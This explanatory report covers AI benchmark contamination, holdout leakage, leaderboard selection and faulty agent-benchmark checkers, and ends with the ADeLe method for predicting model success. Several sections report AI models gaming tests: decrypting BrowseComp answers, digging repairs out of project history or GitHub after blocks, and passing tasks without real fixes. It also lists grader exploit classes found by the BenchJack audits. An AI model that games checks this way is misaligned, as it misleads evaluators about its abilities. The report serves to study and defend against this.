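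Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores that the foundation released on December 4. Under the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. Under a second setup, in which the developer's own software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 97.5%. Even when the games are secret, which score to quote depends on its purpose. The standard setup is better for comparing models, while the second better shows what a model can do with its developer's software.

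In the contest, where programs have to run offline, the best ARC-AGI-3 score was 72.56%. On the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25%. These figures don't show whether there is a gap between the semi-private and private sets, because different systems were tested on each set. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private games than on the public ones, which are harder, and it accepts a difference of up to 15 points. If leaked games raised a score by several points, the increase could go unnoticed within that range.

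Practice on similar games is also hard to rule out. In 2026 Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2%, which ARC Prize credited to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but the results don't show what Anthropic trained on.

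### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days, to solve. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. When Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024, it did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the work. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. Epoch AI received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, and then disclosed the partnership, but didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

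Those facts came out in January 2025, after an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. In the discussion under the post, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Even if OpenAI kept this promise, it could have used the problems to choose between versions of a model, though there is no public evidence that it did. Problems used that way would no longer be held out in the strict sense.

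OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 of them. This held-out set was still unfinished when OpenAI reported that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the result but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version, with more computing power and on a different selection of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that access to the solutions had inflated the earlier one.

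Fifty problems are also too few to catch moderate inflation reliably. Suppose a model can solve 25% of the problems without help from their solutions, but solves 35% of the 250 whose solutions its developer has. The standard error of the difference between its scores on those 250 and on the 50 held-out problems is about 6.8 points, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would miss the 10-point inflation more than half the time. OpenAI could also get around the holdout by having its own mathematicians solve the held-out problems, since it receives their statements.

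The clearest result so far comes from Tier 4, a harder part of the test. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI withheld the solutions to another 20. In early 2026 Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. If access to the solutions had helped, we would expect a higher success rate on the 28. The held-out problems may have been easier, so the result doesn't rule out a small advantage, but it is good evidence against a large one.

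### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

Google's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. The developer could not read the questions, and the evaluators could not copy the model. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, ran a set of prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran its own set. Neither set had been public.

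The test took place in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. An evaluation of this kind generally works as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a record of exactly which program it has loaded.
3. Each side checks this record. If it matches the agreed program, the developer releases the key to the encrypted weights (the model's internal numbers) and the evaluator releases the key to the encrypted prompts.
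4. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave, and only the agreed results leave it.

PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the approvals and the exchange. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators never saw Gemini's weights and that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used the old public model GPT-2 and public questions, so neither side had a secret to protect. The 2026 test was new because both sides entrusted real secrets to the enclave. Google and OpenMined present this as the achievement, and their announcements give no scores for the model.

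The evaluators still had to trust the hardware. The enclave was in Google's own cloud, and people with physical access to a machine have sometimes broken into its enclave, as in the 2025 TEE.fail attack. Evaluators also need to know that the weights in the enclave are those of the model the public will use. An enclave can record a digital fingerprint of the weights, but someone must then check that it matches the product.

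Using an enclave also doesn't show whether the questions are good. MLCommons says of an early version of its safety test, AILuminate, that a good result doesn't mean a model is safe. The test left out several important hazards, and experts had written its prompts to be clear-cut and easy to assess, so they differed from what real users type. Secrecy makes grading errors harder to find, too. If the grader wrongly marks a harmless response as dangerous, the developer can't point out the mistake because it never sees the response.

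### Learning from the scores alone

A developer can overfit to questions it has never read. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the developer is told only how many answers were correct. The developer can submit any list of answers, then change one and submit again. The score goes up if the new answer is right and down if the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the developer can get every answer in at most 101 submissions. Few developers control their model's answers this precisely, but they learn a little about the hidden questions whenever they use a score to decide which version of the model to keep.

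Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem in *The Reusable Holdout*. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 attributes and a label chosen at random, so nothing could predict the label. They then imitated an analyst who keeps consulting the held-out data. The analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a rule to predict the label. The rule was right about 63% of the time on the held-out records, but would have been right only half the time on new records.

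Their remedy is to put a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For each rule the analyst tries, the program calculates the accuracy on both sets:

- If |training accuracy − held-out accuracy| is below a threshold (with some random noise added), it reports the training accuracy.
- Otherwise, it reports the held-out accuracy with random noise added.

As long as the training results agree with the held-out results, the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data. Each time they disagree, the program uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the analyst needs new held-out data. In the same experiment, this program correctly showed that the rule was no better than guessing.

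The method is hard to apply to language models because it needs training data from the same population as the test, and a language model trains on a large part of the internet. Contests such as ARC Prize use a simpler safeguard. Contestants see their scores on the semi-private tasks while they improve their programs, but the final ranking depends on the private tasks. In 2026, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the two ARC-AGI contests, so some entries will have scored well on the semi-private tasks by luck, which doesn't carry over to the private tasks. ARC Prize tells developers of commercial models not to expect repeated tests that they could use to improve their models.

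### The best of 27

How much can a developer gain by testing many versions and publishing the best score? Suppose it tests 27 equally good variants, and each score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed luck with standard error σ. The best score will on average exceed the true score by

σ × ∫ z × 27 × φ(z) × Φ(z)^26 dz ≈ 2.0σ

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. On a test with 500 questions and a true score of 50%, σ is about 2.2 points, so the best variant would score about 54.5%. In reality, variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, which makes the gain smaller. There is also a simple way to see the unfairness. If a competitor tests a single model that is just as good, the best of the 27 will beat it 27 times out of 28.

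Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, and described it in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Visitors to the Arena type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. New prompts arrive constantly, so no answer key can leak. But the Arena let developers test unreleased variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on the Arena.)

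The Arena converts votes into ratings, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. Against opponents of about equal strength, a rating based on m votes has a standard error of roughly 347/√m points. With 3,000 votes for each variant, that is about 6.3 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 13 points by luck. With 1,000 votes each, it would gain about 22. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, the copies' ratings differed by 17 points.

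The Arena's operators replied that variants aren't equally good, and that picking the best one is a legitimate way to improve a product. They also said that votes after a model's release gradually remove any luck in its first rating. Real differences between variants make luck a smaller share of the winner's lead. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the best measured rating exceeds the average by about 2.0 × √(τ² + σ²), and luck accounts for a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of that lead. With τ = 20 and σ = 6.3, the winner would lead the average by about 42 points, of which about 4 would be luck.

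So most of the advantage can be real, but only in the sense that the chosen variant wins more votes. Voters may prefer a cheerful style or a long answer, and a developer that tests 27 variants can choose the one they like best. Meta advertised the Arena rating of an experimental Llama 4 tuned for conversation. When the Arena tested the version that people could download, it ranked far lower. Collecting more votes on the experimental version could not have revealed this, because its rating was mostly accurate for that version but didn't apply to the downloadable one.

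Singh and colleagues also objected that the Arena gave some developers much more data about prompts and votes than others. In their experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena's operators pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment shows that training on typical Arena prompts can help a lot, but it doesn't measure how much any company's Arena rating gained.

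### Errors that outsiders can't find

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the test. By then people had been comparing models on these problems for more than a year, and almost no outsiders could check them. As with the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified, wrong answers in the key usually lower scores, and a model that keeps reproducing them has probably seen the key.

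Public tests have errors too, as OpenAI's audits of coding tests showed, but any user can look for them. Publishing even a small random sample of a secret test would help outsiders judge whether it has many errors. If 42% of the problems are faulty, the chance that 12 random ones are all sound is 0.58^12, or about 0.1%. Epoch AI has published 12 FrontierMath problems. Outsiders can detect a high error rate from a sample like this only if it is representative and people check it as carefully as the auditors did.

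Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions private but publishing the test's design, including what it measures, how it is scored and the evidence that the scores mean what the tester claims. They base this on the SAT, the American university entrance exam, whose makers keep current questions secret but publish studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outsiders can use such studies to judge whether a test is useful without reading it, but they can't use them to find a particular wrong answer in the answer key. To find one, someone independent has to read the questions, or the tester has to publish them once it stops using them.

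## Agent benchmarks that can be passed without doing the task

New or secret questions stop an AI model from remembering the answers, but they don't help if the grader accepts bad work. Accepting bad work is a bigger problem when the model has to carry out a task than when it chooses an answer, because a task can be done, or appear to be done, in many ways.

A test of an agent has four parts. The task sets a goal, such as moving an airline customer to a later flight. The environment is where the agent works, here a copy of the airline's booking system with tools for reading and changing it. When the agent stops, it leaves a final state, which could be a changed database, an edited program or a written answer. A checker, usually a short program, compares the final state with the result the task's author wanted and records a pass or a fail.

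Suppose the checker confirms that the customer has a seat on a later flight but doesn't check whether the agent charged the right fee. An agent that books the seat but charges the wrong fee will pass, however many new customers the testers invent. How much this matters depends on how often the checker accepts botched tasks. If an agent does half its tasks properly, and the checker accepts all of those plus 5% of the botched ones, about 95% of the passes are for tasks done properly. If the checker accepts 90% of the botched tasks, only 53% are, barely more than the 50% there would be with no checker.

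### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, studied 17 popular agent benchmarks and used the common mistakes to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark is meant to measure. A task lacks task validity if the solution is in the agent's own folder, because the agent can solve it by opening a file. Outcome validity means that the checker reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. A repair task with too few tests lacks this, because a wrong repair can pass. The reporting section includes baselines, statistical uncertainty and known flaws.

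Tau-bench tests customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. For these requests, the checker therefore passed any agent that left the database unchanged. They made up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that returned only empty replies scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

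Forbidden requests belong in the test, because a good agent has to recognize them. But the checker couldn't distinguish an agent that applied the rules from one that did nothing. The designers could fix this by pairing each forbidden request with a nearly identical allowed one and giving credit only to an agent that handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing would then score zero on every pair. Zhu and colleagues describe the fault as a failure of task validity in one place and list it under outcome checks in another. Both classifications make sense, because the designers could repair either the tasks or the checker.

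When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their scoring, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without completing a job. KernelBench, which asks for programs that run on graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests varied the numbers in the input data but not the data's shape. On OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, changes to websites since the benchmark's release broke 13 of 46 browser tasks and made one leading agent's score on that part 28 points too low.

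Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web software through known weaknesses. False passes on such a test make an AI model look more dangerous than it is. For one type of attack, the checker looked for a certain command in the database's log without confirming that the database had run it, which overstated agents' performance by 32.5%. Agents succeeded at another type so consistently that the team suspected a bug, and fixing the one they found lowered success rates by 10%.

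### The Berkeley audits

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a program could score well on eight AI benchmarks without attempting any of the tasks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the program scored 100% on five benchmarks, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld.

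The team followed this with a second audit in May. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent reads a benchmark's code, lists its faults and builds a program to exploit them. The program must run through the benchmark's official entry point and take only actions that an AI model could take during a normal test. BenchJack found 219 faults in ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them, this time including OSWorld.

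Wang and colleagues sort the faults into eight classes and provide a 30-question checklist for finding them before a benchmark is released. The table lists each class with one of its remedies.

| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent and the checker share an environment | Run the checker outside the agent's environment |
| The agent can reach the answers | Keep reference answers out of the agent's files |
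| The checker runs code that the agent supplied | Treat the agent's output as data and never execute it |
| An AI judge can mistake the agent's answer for instructions | Mark off the agent's text and compare the verdict with fixed rules |
| The checker matches text too loosely | Require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers |
| The checker skips or mishandles part of the grading | Run a do-nothing agent on every task |
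| The checker trusts results that the agent could have altered | Copy the agent's work out before inspecting it |
| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | Grant only what the task requires |

Shared environments and misplaced trust in results were the most damaging faults because either one usually makes every task exploitable, while a mistake in a single task's grading affects only that task.

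The faults were hard to repair. One round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds brought that share below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and the web-browsing test WebArena. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between these four and the other benchmarks to their original designs. For example, if the agent and the checker run in the same process, a patch can't separate them. A share of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits. The same coding agent, Claude Code, wrote both the attacks and the patches, so a different attacker might find exploits it missed.

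### AI models that found the shortcuts themselves

The Berkeley team went looking for faults. AI models have also found them during ordinary tests, without anyone asking them to.

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes Anthropic's test of several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working together on these questions. On one question, after hundreds of failed searches, the model raised the possibility that such an oddly specific question came from a test. It then checked a list of known benchmarks, identified BrowseComp, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. It did this on two questions, checking the answer with an ordinary search on one and submitting it directly on the other. The same approach failed on 16 more, and in four cases the model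 kept looking for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer. Anthropic did not treat this as a security problem, because it had placed no restrictions on the model's searches.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that an improved detector flagged 11 answers the model had reached by unintended routes in this setup. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight of them right. The score fell by only three questions, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

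Effects have been larger on software repair tests. While the AI company Poolside was training a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) explain that they became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. Each task's copy of the software still contained the project's later history, including the repair, and the model had learned to look up the repair there.

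Poolside removed the later history, but agents looked for the project on the code-sharing site GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, the agents tried web archives and sites that distribute software packages. Some cases were hard to judge. For example, on a graphics task from another benchmark, an agent found a similar program on its author's website and took ideas from it without copying it, as a good programmer might.

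Two groups have blocked such shortcuts to measure how much they raise scores. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, found that Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Multilingual fell from 91.16% under the standard setup to 82.03% under a stricter one. Scores generally fell more for newer models than for older ones, though they fell less for GPT models. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the biggest drop in the study on SWE-Bench Pro.

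### Baselines, isolation and transcripts

The easiest way to find a checker that accepts too much is to give it work that should fail. A do-nothing agent would have exposed the fault in tau-bench in an afternoon. An agent that takes random actions can identify tasks that can be completed by chance. A third baseline withholds the question but keeps everything else, such as the answer options or files. If an AI model still beats random guessing, it is getting information about the answer from something other than the question. Liu and Ding used the same idea to test Centaur by deleting the task instructions. For a web-search test, keeping the question but disconnecting the web shows how many questions the model can answer without searching.

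A benchmark can reject an empty answer and accept the official one, yet still accept bad work. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks, with 23 engineers working 404 hours. In the new version, which has 642 tasks, an empty repair fails every task and the official repair passes every one. Yet *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports wrong repairs that pass 23 of 100 tasks sampled from this version. One wrong repair was supposed to rewrite search queries in general, but it was only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Testers therefore also need baselines that are plausible but wrong.

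Isolating the checker means running it somewhere the agent has never had access to. In the new SWE-Bench Pro, the agent can connect only to the server that runs its AI model. When it finishes, the testers copy its changes into a fresh copy of the software and run the tests there. When agents couldn't download a component they needed, a few built a fake one elsewhere on the machine. Their repairs passed there but failed in the fresh copy, a problem the old setup would have missed. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies the same principle to research agents, which never see the held-out data. A separate agent computes every score with standard code.

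Isolating a model from the web stops it from looking things up, which is part of many real jobs. BrowseComp tests this ability, so the testers can block known leaks but can't cut off the web. Isolation also doesn't affect what a model remembers from training, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the repairs in their benchmark are older than the models they tested. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the new version, but it may still have remembered some of the repairs.

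A test is harder to pass by guessing when its answer format allows many possible answers. If there are K equally likely answers and the agent can make t different guesses, its chance of guessing correctly is t/K. That is 25% for one guess among four options, 0.1% for one guess at a whole number from 0 to 999, and 1% for ten guesses at the same number. If most of the right answers are small numbers, a guesser will do better than this.

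The checker must also accept only replies that give a single answer. In a few tau-bench tasks, the checker only searched the reply for specific text from the database, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, uses a format that worked, in which the agent has to recover a secret string from a computer system. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that all 14 AI models it examined had tried to guess a string on at least one challenge, but none had ever guessed correctly.

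Testers have to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, to find faults that nobody foresaw. Passes deserve the most attention, because only they can inflate a score. CAISI found that several models had passed tasks in its version of CVE-Bench without using the weakness the task was about. In one case, GPT-4o overwhelmed a server with endless data until it stopped responding. Failures are worth reading too. Some of the faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were found only because the tests had rejected a capable agent's reasonable solution.

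There are too many transcripts for people to read without help, so CAISI has an AI model score each one against a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, plus a category for anything else. People then confirm the cases of successful cheating. Adams and colleagues warn that their own AI judges catch only known kinds of cheating. They also told the agent not to copy existing solutions. This reduced the cheating but didn't end it, and it made clear which shortcuts broke the rules. CAISI also recommends stating the rules in the task, partly because scores are easier to compare when every agent has the same permissions.

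### Correcting a score for false passes

If testers know how often a checker accepts botched work, they can estimate what the score should have been. Let q be the share of tasks that the agent passes, f the share of its botched tasks that the checker accepts, and p the share that it really does. If the checker accepts all good work, then

q = p + f × (1 − p)

and therefore

p = (q − f) / (1 − f)

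Suppose an agent passes 300 of 500 tasks (q = 0.6), and the checker wrongly passes 20% of the tasks the agent didn't do (f = 0.2). Then p = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the agent did 250 tasks, and the checker wrongly passed 50 of the other 250.

The formula assumes that the checker never rejects good work. If it accepts only a share s of good work, the denominator becomes s − f, and with s = 0.9 the corrected score rises to 57%. Uncertainty about f also makes the corrected score uncertain. If experts found 20 false passes among 100 botched attempts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%, and the corrected score anywhere from 44% to 55%.

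The most important assumption is that f describes this agent's own failures on these tasks. To measure f, experts can judge a random sample of the agent's attempts without seeing the checker's verdicts, then calculate the share of failed attempts that the checker passed. A do-nothing baseline can show that the checker is faulty, but not how much to subtract from another agent's score. With the tau-bench figures, q = 0.35 and f = 0.38, the formula gives the GPT-4o agent an impossible true score of about −5%. The do-nothing agent passed because it never changed a booking, whereas the GPT-4o agent could fail the same tasks by making a change that the rules forbid, which the checker would catch.

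It is often easier to correct the score using r, the share of passes that are wrong. The corrected score is then q × (1 − r), again assuming that the checker never rejects good work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* reports that 4 of 142 replayed passes (2.8%) were wrong, drawn from eight entries on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. If that rate held for an agent with a score of 80%, its corrected score would be about 78%. It is easy to confuse r with the share of botched jobs that the checker accepts. In the example with 500 tasks, r is 17%, while the checker accepts 20% of the botched jobs.

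Copied solutions need different treatment because an agent that copied might have solved the task anyway. Striking out all 351 copied passes on SWE-Bench Pro would have lowered the model's score by 48 percentage points. When GitHub was blocked, the model failed only 114 of those tasks, which lowered its score by about 16 points. Even that drop may be slightly too large, since agents' results vary between attempts and rerunning a passed task can only lower the score. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the same benchmark in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes, so luck probably explains only a small part of the drop.

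### Whether the reported scores came from cheating

A benchmark with an open shortcut can still produce accurate scores if the agents don't take the shortcut. The Berkeley results show what a program built to cheat can do, but they don't show that any company's published score came from cheating. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine setups on a public leaderboard for three kinds of leak, and could not establish that any of the 27 possible routes was closed. They confirmed incidents in four of the setups, but say these don't establish that the scores were inflated.

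Some reviews of transcripts found little cheating. CAISI described successful cheating as relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. Among 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it found two in which o3 had looked up newer code and five in which o4-mini had passed the tests without a real fix. It found no such cases for GPT-5, though it warned that its reviewer could miss some. Poolside found that all four agent benchmarks in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) were open to cheating. It closed the leaks it knew of in the project histories, ran its models on the patched versions, and found no significant cheating in those runs.

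Wang and colleagues cite the example of IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. Without copying, it would have scored between about 61% and 81%, depending on how many of those tasks it could have solved by itself.

The same fault can also help one AI model much more than another. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety built CheatBench to measure how often models take shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. On a benchmark with an open shortcut, a model that cheats often could outrank a more capable one that doesn't. If newer models are better at finding shortcuts, as Cursor's results suggest for some model families, a rise in scores over time may also be partly due to more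 cheating.

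## ADeLe: predicting success on tasks an AI model has not met

Even an accurate benchmark score is little help in predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, scored 79.8% on problems from the AIME competition, but a user can't tell from this score which problems it will get wrong or how it will do on a different test, and would need a predictive model for that.

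ADeLe, named after its "annotated demand levels", is a method for predicting whether an AI model will answer a question correctly. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published it in *Nature* as *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. ADeLe rates what each question demands, then uses the AI model's results on other rated questions to predict its result on a new one.

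### Rating questions and AI models on the same scales

GPT-4o rates every question using 18 rubrics, which are scoring guides that run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more skill. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

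As a rule of thumb, the share of people who could answer a question falls tenfold with each level, from about one in 100 at level 3 to one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues based this rule on education statistics and left a proper calibration to future work.

An AI model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To measure Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues took the questions where no other demand was rated higher, plotted the model's success rate at each level of that knowledge, and fitted a falling curve. The curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. Unlike a score, this number doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama got 62% of these questions right, and its score would fall below 40% if someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, but its ability would still be 4.3.

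A model's 18 abilities make up a profile, which can explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on the science test GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of the olympiad test OlymMATH, although all three are supposed to test reasoning. The hard olympiad problems demand far more reasoning than GSM8K does, and GPQA also demands a lot of scientific knowledge.

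A nineteenth rating, unguessability, has its own scale from 0 to 100. It is the percentage chance of getting the question wrong by guessing or by following obvious cues, so a question with four equally plausible options gets 75 and a good open-ended question gets 100. Without this rating, a predictive model could treat a question with an easy format as if its content were easy.

### From ratings to a probability

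Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same title, give a simple formula for combining abilities and demands. In the version that ranked questions best, the predicted chance of success is

S = [ (Σ σ(aᵢ − dᵢ)^0.25 + g^0.25) / 19 ]^4

where aᵢ is the AI model's ability on scale i, dᵢ is the question's demand, the sum runs over the 18 scales, and g is the chance of guessing correctly. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns each margin into a number between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when ability equals demand.

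The DeepSeek model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in learning and abstraction. A typical GSM8K problem demands 2, 1 and 0. The margins are 2.5, 3.3 and 4.2, which σ converts to 0.92, 0.96 and 0.99. If each of the other 15 abilities exceeds its demand by 3 levels, σ gives 0.95 for each. If the answer is also impossible to guess (g = 0), the formula predicts a 77% chance of success. With four answer options, g would be 0.25 and the prediction would rise to 90%.

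An olympiad problem might demand 5, 5 and 4 on the same three scales, with everything else unchanged and no options. The three values fall to 0.38, 0.33 and 0.55, but the prediction falls only to 68%. The formula puts the two problems in the right order, but 68% is far too high for a kind of problem that the model solves 13% of the time. The formula takes a sort of average, so the 15 high values outweigh the three low ones.

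For their main results, Zhou and colleagues therefore used a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that are learned from examples. Each tree uses a question's ratings ("is logical reasoning above 3?") to place it in a group of similar past questions, then returns the share of that group that the AI model got right. The forest averages the trees' results and can learn that a single excessive demand is enough to cause failure. Each AI model has its own forest, trained in about four seconds on a laptop. The forest needs only the 19 ratings and the AI model's past results, not the ability profile.

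### Ranking and calibration

Zhou and colleagues measured the quality of predictions in two ways. The first, AUROC, measures ranking. It is the probability that the predictive model gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the AI model got right than to a randomly chosen question that it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

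The second, expected calibration error, measures whether the probabilities can be taken at face value. It sorts the predictions into ten bands (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compares the average prediction in each band with the share of questions the AI model really got right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average prediction in band b − actual success rate in band b|

where n_b is the number of questions in the band and n is the total. If a band's predictions average 75% and the AI model gets 70% of its questions right, the gap is 0.05.

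A predictive model needs both good calibration and a high AUROC. GPT-4o got 71% of all the questions right, so a model that gave it a 71% chance of success on every question would be almost perfectly calibrated on a random sample of them. But that model's AUROC would be 0.5, because it would give easy and hard questions the same chance.

### Three ways of withholding questions

The validation covered 15 AI models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues compared ADeLe with two other predictors, both of which use a question's wording without any ratings. One is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that they trained to predict whether a given AI model would answer a question correctly. The training took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The other predictor turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning,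 averages the lists, and feeds the result to a random forest.

The first test withheld questions at random, the second withheld whole tasks, and the third withheld whole benchmarks. Each cell shows AUROC (higher is better), then calibration error (lower is better). The averages give more weight to AI models that got more questions right.

| Withheld from training | ADeLe | Trained Llama | Word averages |
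|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.805 / 0.032 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.740 / 0.047 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.692 / 0.121 | 0.480 / 0.114 |

On random questions, ADeLe and the trained Llama rank equally well. ADeLe leads by 0.022 on new tasks and 0.055 on new benchmarks. The word averages do reasonably well on random questions but worse than chance on new benchmarks. ADeLe's advantage in calibration is larger than its advantage in ranking in all three settings, as *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* also notes for new tasks. On new benchmarks, ADeLe's probabilities are off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama.

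The random split separates the three so weakly because a predictive model can do well on it by identifying which benchmark a question came from. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic. From each benchmark's size and GPT-4o's score on it, we can calculate that a forecaster using only the source of each question would have an AUROC of about 0.81. For GPT-4o, ADeLe scored 0.88, the trained Llama 0.88 and the word averages 0.85. Most of the apparent skill on the random split could therefore come from identifying the source, which doesn't help when the whole benchmark is withheld.

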